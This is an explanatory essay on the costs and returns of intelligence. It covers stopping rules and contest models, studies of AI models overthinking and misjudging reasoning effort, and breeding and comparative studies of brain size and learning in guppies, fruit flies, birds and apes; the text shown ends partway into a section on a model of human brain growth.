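# When extra intelligence stops paying for itself in competition

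## How to tell when more thinking is worth its cost

Intelligence helps in most kinds of competition, but it always uses resources. Brains burn calories, research departments spend money on salaries, and AI models use computing power. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have all asked how much intelligence is worth having, and their reasoning is much the same for animals, companies and machines.

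Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company. By midnight the company has its orders from newsstands in three cities, and its trucks need their routes by 5 a.m. Each city has a default set of routes, which a computer program can improve. The longer the program works on one city, the more money the company saves there, but the less time is left for the other two. The company has to decide how to divide the five hours among the cities, and whether a sixth hour would be worth delaying the trucks.

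The program performs cognition in the broad sense of gathering and processing information to choose better actions, whether a brain, an organisation or a machine does it. Plotting the savings in one city against the hours spent on its routes gives a score curve, which shows performance on a task against the resources used to think about it. The marginal return is what one more unit of those resources adds to the payoff. When the score is itself money, as with the trucks, the marginal return is the slope of the score curve.

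### The stopping rule

A lone thinker should keep thinking until the next unit of thinking adds no more than it costs. An hour of computing that saves a company $50 is worth buying at $20 but not at $80. The average return doesn't matter, because the next hour may be a waste even if the earlier hours returned ten times their cost.

A worked example shows what the rule implies. Suppose success at a task earns a prize of V dollars, and each tenfold rise in spending adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If x is the amount spent, the expected profit is:

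V × (chance at $1 + 0.10 × log₁₀ x) − x

The next dollar raises the chance of success by 0.10 / (x ln 10), where ln 10 is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.303. Multiplying by V gives what that dollar earns, and the best spend is the point where it earns exactly a dollar:

x = V × 0.10 / ln 10 ≈ 0.0434 × V

For a $100 task, the best amount to spend is about $4.34. Stopping at $1 would save $3.34 but give up $6.38 in expected winnings. Spending $43.43 would raise the chance of success by another 10 percentage points, worth $10, but cost about $39 more. The best amount grows with the stakes, and with this score curve it grows in direct proportion, so for a $10,000 task it is $434.

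The formula holds only over a middle range, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100% and the curve must flatten before it gets there. It also doesn't show whether to start thinking at all. If a free guess succeeds nearly as often as $4.34 worth of thought, the thinker should guess. The stopping point depends as much on the cost of thinking as on the prize. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this by contrasting a driver who meets a sudden obstacle with a person choosing a retirement investment. The driver has plenty at stake, but each second of deliberation makes a crash more likely.

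AI models do not reliably match how much they think to the stakes. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The models could see how many points each question carried, and had a single allowance for the whole exam, measured in tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word). The correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it ranged from 0.00 to 0.11. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the same questions were arranged with the easiest first. None of the seven is among today's best models, so newer ones may do better.

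The stopping rule works well when each extra hour of thinking adds no more than the one before, but the newspaper's curves don't follow that pattern. With five hours, the most the company can save is 2.5 units, for instance by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six hours it can save 4, but it has to change the whole night's plan and give all six to the third city. The sixth hour adds 1.5 units, three times the average of the first five. Conitzer and Sandholm think flat stretches followed by gains are common, because some programs have a setup phase that improves nothing and others stall until they switch to a different search method. Stopping at the first unproductive hour would miss those later gains.

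It is also hard to know how much more thinking would improve the result. Many AI companies now sell an effort setting that makes a model reason for longer at a higher price. Users choose the setting before they know how hard the task is, and they see the result only at the setting they chose, so a success doesn't show whether a cheaper one would have done as well. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call this a credence good, the economists' term for a service whose buyers can't judge how much of it they needed even after they have had it.

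### When rivals are thinking too

So far the payoff has depended on the thinker's own performance. But in much of competition payoffs are relative, meaning they depend on rank against rivals, so one firm in a race will still come last even if every firm becomes twice as clever.

Economists study this with contests, in which a player's chance of the prize depends on its effort relative to its rivals' effort. In the simplest one, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, the chance of winning equals one's share of the total effort. Let the prize be $100 and let a rival spend y dollars. A player who spends x wins with probability x / (x + y), and the next dollar adds 100y / (x + y)² to expected winnings. Setting that equal to $1 gives the best reply:

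x = √(100y) − y

Two equal players settle where each is making the best reply to the other, and that happens at $25 apiece. In general each spends a quarter of the prize and expects to keep a quarter, as Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically equivalent contests*, set out. Each player still wins half the time, so each nets $25. Had neither spent anything, each would have had the same even chance for free, worth $50. (Unequal players spend and win differently.)

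Neither player has made a mistake by spending $25. The next dollar would raise either player's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth $1, so both are following the stopping rule. Neither would gain by holding back alone. If one spends only $1, the other's best reply is to spend $9, which wins nine times in ten and nets an expected $81, while the player who spent $1 nets an expected $9.

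The waste shows up as a gap between the private return, which is what an investment earns the investor, and the social return, which is what it earns everyone together. If one player spends $25 and the other spends nothing, the one who spends is certain to win, so matching a rival's $25 gives a player an even chance at $100 that the player would not otherwise have. The two players' combined $50 earns them nothing as a group, because there is still only one $100 prize. For the newspaper's trucks, the two returns are about equal. The social return can also be larger, as when a discovery helps people who did not pay for it.

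Lawsuits fit the model fairly well. Chowdhury and Sheremeta compare the "American system," in which each side pays its own legal costs, with the "Marshall system," in which the winner also pays the loser's costs. They show that both systems lead to the same spending and the same expected payoff for players who are indifferent to risk. They also cite earlier proofs that certain models of patent races and research tournaments reduce to the same contest.

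Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* reviewed laboratory contests and found that players spent a median of 72% more than theory predicts. At that rate, each player in the $100 contest would spend $43 for an expected profit of $7. Possible explanations include error, a taste for winning and a distorted sense of the odds, and better thinking seems likely to correct only the error.

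### Three ways thinking stops paying

More thinking can stop being worthwhile because the gain no longer justifies the resources it takes, because rivals cancel the gain by thinking more themselves, or because further thought makes the choice worse. These reasons are easy to confuse, but reducing the resources that thinking takes affects each one very differently.

Suppose the price of computing halves. A lone worker on the $100 task above still spends $4.34 but gets twice as much computing, which raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points, a gain of about $3. If the price halves for both players in the contest, each still spends $25 and buys twice as much effort, but still wins half the time. When more thinking makes a choice worse, it isn't worth doing even if it's free.

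Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort could not produce more successes. On one set of programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol cost $0.27 per task at its low setting and $1.24 at its extra-high setting. Across all the models and tests, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. Selecting tasks this way leaves only easy ones, so the figures measure waste on easy work, not the value of effort in general.

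More thinking can do harm when a model doesn't know when to stop. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) builds a theory of AI reasoning on the assumption that it can't, because a model with a longer allowance can always reproduce a shorter chain of reasoning. That holds for a model that knows when to stop, since it doesn't have to use the whole allowance. But Sun and colleagues found that the effort setting acts more like a multiplier on computing than a limit, so a model on high effort keeps going even when it could stop.

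Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested what happens when a model keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each step and made it answer immediately, to find the first step at which it would have been right. They called any reasoning past that point verbose overthinking if the final answer was still right and harmful overthinking if it was wrong. In models that reason about images, stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average.

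That figure overstates the benefit of stopping early, because only someone who already knows the answer can pick the first right one, and a model that drifts between guesses will sometimes land on it by luck. But models abandoned a correct answer in 24% of questions with free-form answers and 11% of multiple-choice questions, whereas luck alone should have made this more common in multiple-choice questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also found that two small open models abandoned correct answers as their reasoning grew longer. The evidence for stronger models is more limited. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at the next setting up, but it tried each task only once per setting. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another test, such reversals appeared about as often as expected by chance.

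### Deciding how long to decide

The stopping rule considers only the amount of thinking, but a thinker usually also has to choose between particular computations, such as examining a chess move or running a test. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of each computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the time it takes. In *Rational Metareasoning*, Liu (1999) summarises their ideal procedure as repeatedly doing whichever computation has the highest value until every value is negative, then taking the action that currently looks best.

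A computation is worth something only if its result might change the action. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot can dig at one site at most. One site may hold gold, worth 5, another silver, worth 3, and a third copper, worth 2. An empty hole is worth 0, and staying put is worth 1. The chance of gold is one in eight, and silver and copper each have an even chance. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, for an expected value of 1.5. A perfect test for silver raises the expected value to 2, because half the time the robot digs and gets 3, and half the time it avoids an empty hole and takes an option worth 1 instead. So the test is worth 0.5 before subtracting its cost.

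Now suppose that the test has found silver. The robot also has a fairly accurate test for gold, which comes up positive 17.5% of the time, and after a positive result the gold site is worth an expected 3.33. The robot would then switch from a sure 3 to an expected 3.33 about one time in six, so the gold test is worth 0.06. Before the silver test, it was worth 0.32. It is worth less now because its result is less likely to change the robot's decision, even though nothing about the gold has changed.

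Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that under the best policy, the expected cost of thinking never exceeds the value of perfect information, which is what free and infallible answers would add. For the robot, that limit is about 1.09. The limit applies only to the average. In a close case the evidence can keep returning to even, and the thinker may rightly end up using more resources than the decision was worth, because past costs are no reason to stop if the next step is still expected to be worth its own cost.

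Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, noted that resources committed to planning the thinking are no longer available for the thinking. The planning can easily be harder than the thinking. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing a night of computing time between cities is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. This holds even if the company knows all its score curves in advance, though the problem becomes easy if every curve only flattens.

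One shortcut is to look a single step ahead and stop thinking if that step isn't worth taking. Hay and colleagues showed that this rule tends to stop too early, since changing one's mind often takes more than one new piece of evidence. Looking further ahead gave poor results in the experiments of *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), where errors accumulated from one predicted step to the next.

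Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* avoids the regress of deliberating about how much to deliberate. The designer looks for the program that performs best across all the decisions the machine will face, rather than the best deliberation before each one. That program may think too long about one problem and too little about another, and still beat any that stops to calculate the ideal each time. Sun and colleagues tried a simple program of this sort, which starts at the lowest effort setting and moves up only when a check shows that the answer failed. It matched or beat the fixed top setting on every model and every test, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. However, it needs a reliable check, which many decisions lack.

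## Guppies and fruit flies bred for bigger brains or better learning

Animals give up energy, growth and time for intelligence. Biologists measure the overall result as fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants an animal leaves. Breeding experiments give better evidence of these tradeoffs than comparisons between species, which can't isolate the effect of brain size because species with different brain sizes also differ in diet, lifespan and much else. Researchers start with one population, breed only from the animals with the largest brains or the best memories, and later measure what else has changed.

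### Guppies with larger brains

In 2011 Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues began breeding guppies, small fish from Trinidad, for brain size. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Nobody can weigh the brain of a living fish, so the researchers let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each brain against the weight expected for a fish of that length, and added the two parents' scores. Out of 75 pairs, the offspring of the 15 highest-scoring pairs founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the 15 lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained one. The researchers did this with three separate stocks, giving six lines.

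Within two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger for their body size than the small-brained lines. By the fifth generation the gap was 15.4%, and the lines differed by 11.9% in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*. Body size stayed the same.

The fish with larger brains did better in some learning tests. Large-brained females beat small-brained ones in a test of learning about numbers, and Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* that large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. But when researchers gave 96 seventh-generation females a test in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how the fish went about learning. The biologists Healy and Rowe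 disputed that the number test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the result in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

The large-brained guppies had smaller guts and tended to have fewer offspring. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first 10 weeks. They digested food no more efficiently than small-brained females, so better digestion wasn't making up for their smaller guts.

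Kotrschal and colleagues tested whether a larger brain helps guppies survive. They built six artificial streams and put 800 adults in each, about 200 of each sex and brain type. During the first six weeks, with no predators, about 99% of the fish survived, and brain size made no difference. The researchers then added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week.

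By week 20, 50.2% of the large-brained females were still alive (about 100 per stream), compared with 43.6% of the small-brained females (about 87). Among males, 38.3% of the large-brained and 40.0% of the small-brained ones survived, a difference well within chance.

Kotrschal and colleagues think that large-brained females were better at evading the predator. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier to spot and cancelled the benefit of a larger brain. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not systematically observe the hunting. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained guppies of both sexes also explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress. This bolder personality could affect survival without any improvement in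 thinking.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than a sample of 4,800 fish would suggest. The fish all came from three large-brained and three small-brained lines, so a chance inherited difference in one line could have a large effect on the results. The difference between the sexes was statistically significant in the count of final survivors (P = 0.011) but not in the analysis of how long the fish lived (P = 0.074).

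It is still unclear whether the benefits of larger brains outweighed the drawbacks, because the weekly counts covered the marked adults but not their young. Large-brained females were 15% more likely to survive. If a female's number of offspring is simply her chance of survival times the size of her broods, that advantage would make up for broods up to 13% smaller. Without a predator, large-brained females would have no survival advantage to make up for smaller broods. The researchers also fed the fish almost as much as they would eat, so the extra energy a larger brain needs was less of a burden than it would be in a river where food is short.

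The streams held only guppies from lines with enlarged or reduced brains, with no ordinary guppies for comparison. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a large brain over a small one, not over a normal one. Normal guppies' brains are somewhere in between and may already be about the best size for their circumstances.

### Fruit flies that learn faster

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning and compared them with unselected flies. Kawecki describes the method in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. The researchers offered the flies two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. One also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later, the flies chose again between orange and pineapple, this time without quinine. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on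 the fruit that had not been bitter before. They switched the bitter fruit from one generation to the next, so an inborn taste for orange did not help.

At first the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, every selected population had evolved a clear response, while the unselected flies still showed none. With enough training the unselected flies could reach similar scores, but they learned more slowly and lost most of the response within an hour. The selected flies still showed it after three hours.

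The selected flies were also better at a very different task, learning to avoid an odour that came with violent shaking, and they remembered it better a day later. Learning may not always be so general, though, so a single test can be a poor guide to an animal's general ability. Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, tested two closely related fly species with quinine. One showed no learning, although other researchers had found that it could learn to avoid an odour paired with electric shock. The other learned to avoid tastes that came with quinine, but moved towards visual patterns that came with it.

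Kawecki considers two reasons why flies had not already become better learners. They might lack the necessary genetic variation, or better learning might do them more harm than good. The flies' rapid improvement in the experiment rules out the first, at least for this kind of learning, so he and his colleagues looked for the disadvantages of learning better.

Larvae from the populations selected for better learning were worse at competing for limited food. Only adult females choose where to lay eggs, so the flies had this disadvantage before they could use the ability for that task, and males had it without ever using the ability that way. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) looked for a separate disadvantage from using the ability by comparing flies that repeatedly had to learn with genetically similar flies that did not. An animal can reduce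 this second disadvantage by learning less, but it is born with the first.

Mery and Kawecki reported in 2005 that long-term memory left flies more vulnerable to drying out. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, cites this result as one of several signs that better cognition can lower fitness.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives. They also found that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, though the gap disappeared with age. On its own, the first result might be a side effect of breeding from a limited number of flies. The second is harder to explain that way, because those flies lived longer and still learned less. Kawecki also reports that flies that had adapted to poor food as larvae became worse at learning.

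### How large the costs really are

Breeding for other traits can also make larvae worse competitors. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* lists experiments in which this happened after selection for fast development or for resistance to disease or parasites. So the weaker larvae in Mery and Kawecki's experiment may reflect a general side effect of selecting for almost any trait, rather than something specific to learning. That would still be a drawback of evolving better learning, but we could infer little from it about the demands learning places on a fly's nervous system.

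*What are the costs of learning?* reports much smaller drawbacks in parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly. They lived as long as ordinary wasps, laid as many eggs and had similar fat reserves. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning slowly fell back towards its original level once the researchers stopped selecting for it. If fast learning had no drawbacks, there would have been no obvious reason for it to decline.

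The wasps lived in comfortable conditions, which may have hidden some of the disadvantages. An animal with plenty of food can support a nervous system that needs more energy without giving up much else. The fly larvae did worse when they competed for limited food, and the harm linked to memory appeared in flies short of water. Tests in comfortable laboratories probably understate the disadvantages of intelligence in the wild.

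The small number of generations could have the opposite effect. In a few dozen generations, selection mostly works with gene variants already present, and some of these may improve learning while doing harm elsewhere. Over thousands of generations, other genes that reduce the harm could spread. When researchers crossed two of the fly populations bred for learning, the hybrids performed worse than their parents, which suggests that the populations had improved through different genes. If there are several ways to become a better learner, some may do less harm than others, and a short experiment won't necessarily produce the least harmful one.

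Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the idea that larger brains come at the expense of the gut, was wary of extending the guppy result to other species, National Geographic reported in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*. She wanted the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice, where a larger brain might come at the expense of something other than the gut.

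### When learning beats a fixed preference

Whether learning is worth its cost also depends on the environment. Dunlap and Stephens (2016) point out in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* that change can make learning less useful, although learning is commonly thought to help animals cope with change. If the best food differs from one generation to the next, an inborn preference will often be wrong, and learning helps. But if the best food changes soon after an animal has learned about it, what it learned no longer applies.

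Dunlap and Stephens (2009) separated these two effects in *Components of change and the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. The first is the fixity of the best action, meaning how consistently the same choice is best. The second is the reliability of experience, meaning how well an animal's experience predicts which choice will be best.

A simple condition follows from these two quantities. Suppose there are two options, and the right choice is worth V. One option is best in a fraction f of generations, where f is at least half, and experience points to the right option with probability r. An animal with a fixed preference for the usual best option earns V × f on average. An animal that follows its experience earns V × r, minus the cost of learning, c. Learning is better when:

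r − f > c / V

The table below uses made-up numbers, with a right choice worth 100 and learning costing 5.

| How often the same option is best (f) | How often experience is right (r) | Fixed preference earns | Learner earns | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 45 | Fixed preference |
| 50% | 90% | 50 | 85 | Learning |
| 80% | 90% | 80 | 85 | Learning |
| 90% | 92% | 90 | 87 | Fixed preference |
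| 100% | 90% | 100 | 85 | Fixed preference |

In the fourth row, choices based on experience are right slightly more often than the fixed preference, but the gain is too small to outweigh the disadvantages of learning. In the first row, the environment is as changeable as possible, and learning still fails because choices based on experience are no better than chance.

The condition is the same for a more sophisticated animal that has an inborn preference but follows experience when experience is the better guide. In the third row, where f is 80% and r is 90%, experience would contradict the inborn preference in 26 of 100 generations and be right in 18 of those, so the animal should follow it. If the two percentages were swapped, experience would be right in only 8 of the 26. The animal should then ignore its experience, and the ability to learn would be useless even if it had no drawbacks,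 just as a test is useless to the gold-seeking robot if it can't change where the robot digs.

Dunlap and Stephens tested the idea by breeding flies for 30 generations under different combinations of fixity and reliability, again using quinine to teach them which option to avoid. In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports that the combination of the two determined whether the flies evolved to learn. A second experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours over 40 generations. Flies became better at learning about whichever cue was reliable than about the other, rather than better at learning in general.

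This is stronger evidence than a comparison between wild species because the researchers controlled the environment. But repeating the work will take time. According to Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition*, Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved flies when it shut down during the pandemic and is still analyzing the data it had collected.

Other results fit the condition less well. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, found that learning improved even in flies for which the same choice was always best, as in the last row of the table. This may be because the table compares fully evolved strategies, while a population that has not yet evolved the right inborn preference can still benefit from learning.

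In the 2024 paper *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals also evolved learning under a wide range of conditions. They gave up feeding time to learn, and made up for it with better choices afterwards. How often the environment changed, and by how much, had little effect on the amount of learning that evolved. This is compatible with Dunlap and Stephens's result, because an environment can change often and still give animals reliable experience between changes.

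In all of these cases the animal is learning about food or danger, and its success does not depend on how well other animals learn. But in competition for mates, a male gains by doing better than his rivals. Brian Hollis and Kawecki removed that competition by forcing male fruit flies into monogamy. After a few dozen generations the flies were worse at learning, The New York Times (2014) reported. Part of the benefit of learning may therefore come from competition with other flies, and that part can disappear even when food and danger stay the same.

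## Which wild animals can afford large brains

The main drawback of a large brain for a wild animal is the energy it uses. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses 20–25% of the body's energy at rest. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the share is about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals. In human children, it is 44% at age five and roughly 87% at birth. Humans don't use more energy at rest than other mammals of their size, so other parts of the body must use less to make up for the brain's larger share.

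A hungry animal can stop growing or breeding for a while, but it can't cut the energy supply to its brain without risking lasting harm. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) argue that this need for constant energy limits how large a brain can evolve. An animal that eats well for eleven months may still be unable to sustain a large brain if food runs short in the twelfth.

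### How large a brain an ape can feed

Gorillas are much heavier than humans but have much smaller brains. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, attributed this to the limited number of hours an ape can spend eating. They relied on an earlier finding, from *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, that a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, at about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day per billion neurons.

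They then estimated how much an ape can eat in an hour. According to *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, they used data on ten primate species, in which hourly intake rises with body mass to the power 0.526. The energy needed to run the rest of the body rises faster, roughly with body mass to the power 0.75. If M is body mass, N is the number of neurons in billions, and a and b are constants, the time an ape must spend feeding is:

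hours per day = (a × M^0.75 + 6 × N) / (b × M^0.526)

Doubling an ape's mass raises its energy needs, excluding the brain's, by 68% but its hourly intake by only 44%, so it has to feed 17% longer. A bigger body therefore uses up feeding time that could have supported more neurons.

Press Herald reported that a gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons to have a brain that is 2% of its body mass, as a human does, and that these neurons would use 732 kcal a day, which would take the gorilla an extra 2 hours and 12 minutes to eat. A caption from the study, quoted by ZME Science, says humans and Neanderthals would both have needed to feed for well over eight hours a day on the raw diet of other primates. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argued that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available.

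The figure of 6 kcal a day per billion neurons looks high. At that rate, the 90 billion or so neurons in a human brain would need 540 kcal a day, but the brain uses only 300–375 kcal, which is 20–25% of the roughly 1,500 kcal an adult uses at rest. Using that range instead would cut the gorilla's extra feeding time to about an hour and a half or less.

Another explanation for the gorilla's small brain is its diet. National Geographic pointed out that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take longer to provide the same energy as other foods. It also pointed out that our ancestors could have got their extra energy from meat and fat instead of cooking. Both objections concern how much energy an ape gets from an hour of feeding, but any ape still has to fuel its neurons from that energy.

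### What animals give up

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* describes it as the idea that a better diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller gut, and that the energy saved went to a larger brain. In 2009 Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed the broader expensive-brain hypothesis, in which an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy overall or by using less for digestion, growth or reproduction.

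The guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts, as Aiello and Wheeler would predict, but the pattern doesn't hold across mammals. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species, including 23 primates, after allowing for differences in lean body mass. According to *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*, they found that species with larger brains had less fat, but their guts and other energy-intensive organs were no smaller. This may be because fat and clever foraging both help an animal survive a food shortage, so an animal with one has less need of the other. Humans could still be an exception to the general pattern, with a smaller gut having helped free energy for a larger brain.

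Apparent tradeoffs between organs can also have other causes. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* notes that one study found smaller testes in bats with larger brains, but that the relationship disappeared when researchers accounted for how each species was adapted to forage.

African electric fish seem to support large brains by taking in more energy rather than using less in the rest of the body. They sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and some have very large brains for their size. In 2016 Kimberley Sukhum, Bruce Carlson and colleagues found little sign that the species with larger brains had smaller organs elsewhere. Those species used more oxygen at rest and coped less well when oxygen was scarce. Marsupials with larger brains appear to put less energy into reproduction. Isler reported in 2011 that marsupials follow the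 general mammalian pattern, in which species with larger brains produce fewer young.

The expensive-brain hypothesis fits all of these cases, but partly because it allows so many ways of meeting a large brain's energy needs that few results could contradict it. A later version makes more specific predictions because it states who meets those needs and when.

### Parents who feed their young

A young animal has to grow a brain before that brain can help it find food. Growing brains also use more energy per gram than adult ones, because they are forming and removing many connections. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem, and think parents solve it by supplying the energy through eggs, the womb, milk, food or warmth. If so, brains should grow quickly while parents provide for their young and slowly afterwards, and species whose parents provide more should have larger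 brains.

Both predictions hold up fairly well. In mammals, the brain has largely finished growing by weaning. Birds that feed their chicks in the nest, such as songbirds, have larger adult brains for their body size than birds whose chicks find their own food, such as ducks, even though the chicks that feed themselves hatch with more developed brains. In a study of 1,176 bird species, those that fed their young for longer had larger brains. After researchers accounted for this, group size and the length of social bonds explained almost nothing more about brain size.

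In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) extended the comparison to fish, amphibians and reptiles, with 2,580 species in all. Species with larger newborns had larger adult brains in several groups that guard their eggs, carry them or nourish the embryos, but not among cold-blooded animals that abandon their eggs. The brain also uses a larger share of an animal's energy when the body is colder, because its energy use falls less than the rest of the body's. In a smaller sample of 1,059 species, those with warmer bodies had larger brains, and the effects of temperature and newborn size reinforced each other.

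Sharks and rays, most of which are cold-blooded, show that an animal doesn't have to be warm-blooded to evolve a fairly large brain. Nearly half of the species in the study nourish their embryos, and for their body size their brains are about as large as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves. However, Song and colleagues had to use water temperature as a stand-in for the body temperature of fish, and many sharks and rays are warmer than the water around them.

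These comparisons can't establish that parental care came first. A parent with a larger brain may be better at finding food and protecting its young, so large brains could also have made longer care possible.

### Large and small brains in harsh winters

An animal that can support a large brain may still do better with a smaller one. Many biologists expect large brains to be most useful where conditions change a lot, because a flexible animal can find new food when its usual supply runs out. They call this the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

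Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, compared brain size relative to body size in 1,280 non-migratory bird species, grouped by climate. In most of the world, relative brain size followed a bell curve. But the regions with the coldest and least predictable winters had more large-brained and more small-brained species than expected by chance, and almost none in between.

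Large-brained birds such as crows, owls and woodpeckers have colonised variable climates, but so have grouse, which have some of the smallest brains for their size of any birds. The small-brained species in these regions live largely on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter but require a large gut to digest. They also tend to lay many eggs, so their numbers can recover after a bad winter, and nearly all have large bodies. Small-brained birds in the tropics are much more varied. Among 623 migratory species, which leave before winter, there was no gap between small and large brain sizes relative to body size.

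Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is the worst size to have in these places. It doesn't help a bird enough to find food through the winter, but it uses energy that could have gone to a bigger gut or more eggs. The newspaper company had a similar problem with its delivery routes, where extra computing on the third city achieved little until the company added enough. Fristoe and Botero inferred this pattern in brain size from which species live where, but did not measure how many birds of each kind die in winter.

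If this is right, small-brained birds could not easily have evolved large brains in such a climate, because the first small increases in brain size would have done more harm than good. That fits earlier evidence that large-brained groups of birds evolved in more stable climates and moved into variable ones later. Harsh winters may therefore have determined which existing birds could live there, without causing larger brains to evolve.

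Common shrews change the size of their brains with the seasons. They stay active all winter and have to eat almost constantly. In 2018 Javier Lázaro and colleagues reported that shrews in southern Germany had brains about 21% lighter in winter than in summer, and regained much of the lost mass in spring. In a test of spatial learning, shrews caught in winter travelled further to find food than those caught in summer or spring. The smaller brain seems to make a shrew worse at finding its way, but it takes less food to maintain when food is scarcest.

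### Food or company

The hypotheses so far concern food and survival, but the social-brain hypothesis holds that large brains evolved mainly to deal with other members of the same species, by forming alliances, tracking relationships, and deceiving others or avoiding deception. Because rivals can get smarter too, social life could drive an arms race in which brains keep growing.

Comparisons between species haven't settled whether ecology or social life better explains brain size. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that diet was consistently linked to brain size in primates, with some evidence for social life as well. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. For human ancestors, *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) calls the evidence for ecology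 relatively weak and argues that climate and parasites mattered much less than population density. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) compared 1,886 species and found that brain size was related to social bonds and territories, but in the opposite direction from what the social-brain hypothesis predicts.

The disagreement exists partly because brain size is a loose measure of cognition. Elephants and whales have heavier brains than humans but fewer neurons in the cortex, the part most associated with reasoning, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. Much of the brain size of electric fish comes from an enormous cerebellum, which expanded along with their electric sense, so their large brains may be weak evidence of general intelligence. Even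 among humans, brain size explains only a modest part of the differences in intelligence.

Studies of total brain size can also miss a social effect on one region. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* compares primates by how far they travel each day, as a sign of how hard food is to find, and by population density, as a sign of how complex their social lives are. The two had a similar influence on the size of the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain, but population density had much less influence than distance travelled on the size of the whole brain.

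### A model of human brain growth

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a mathematical model to calculate how large a brain would evolve if an animal faced different kinds of problems.

The model follows females from birth. Each one divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn and remember more skills, which help her get more energy to grow and reproduce. The figures for how much energy brain and body tissue need come from measurements of people. The model then finds the pattern of growth that evolution would favour.

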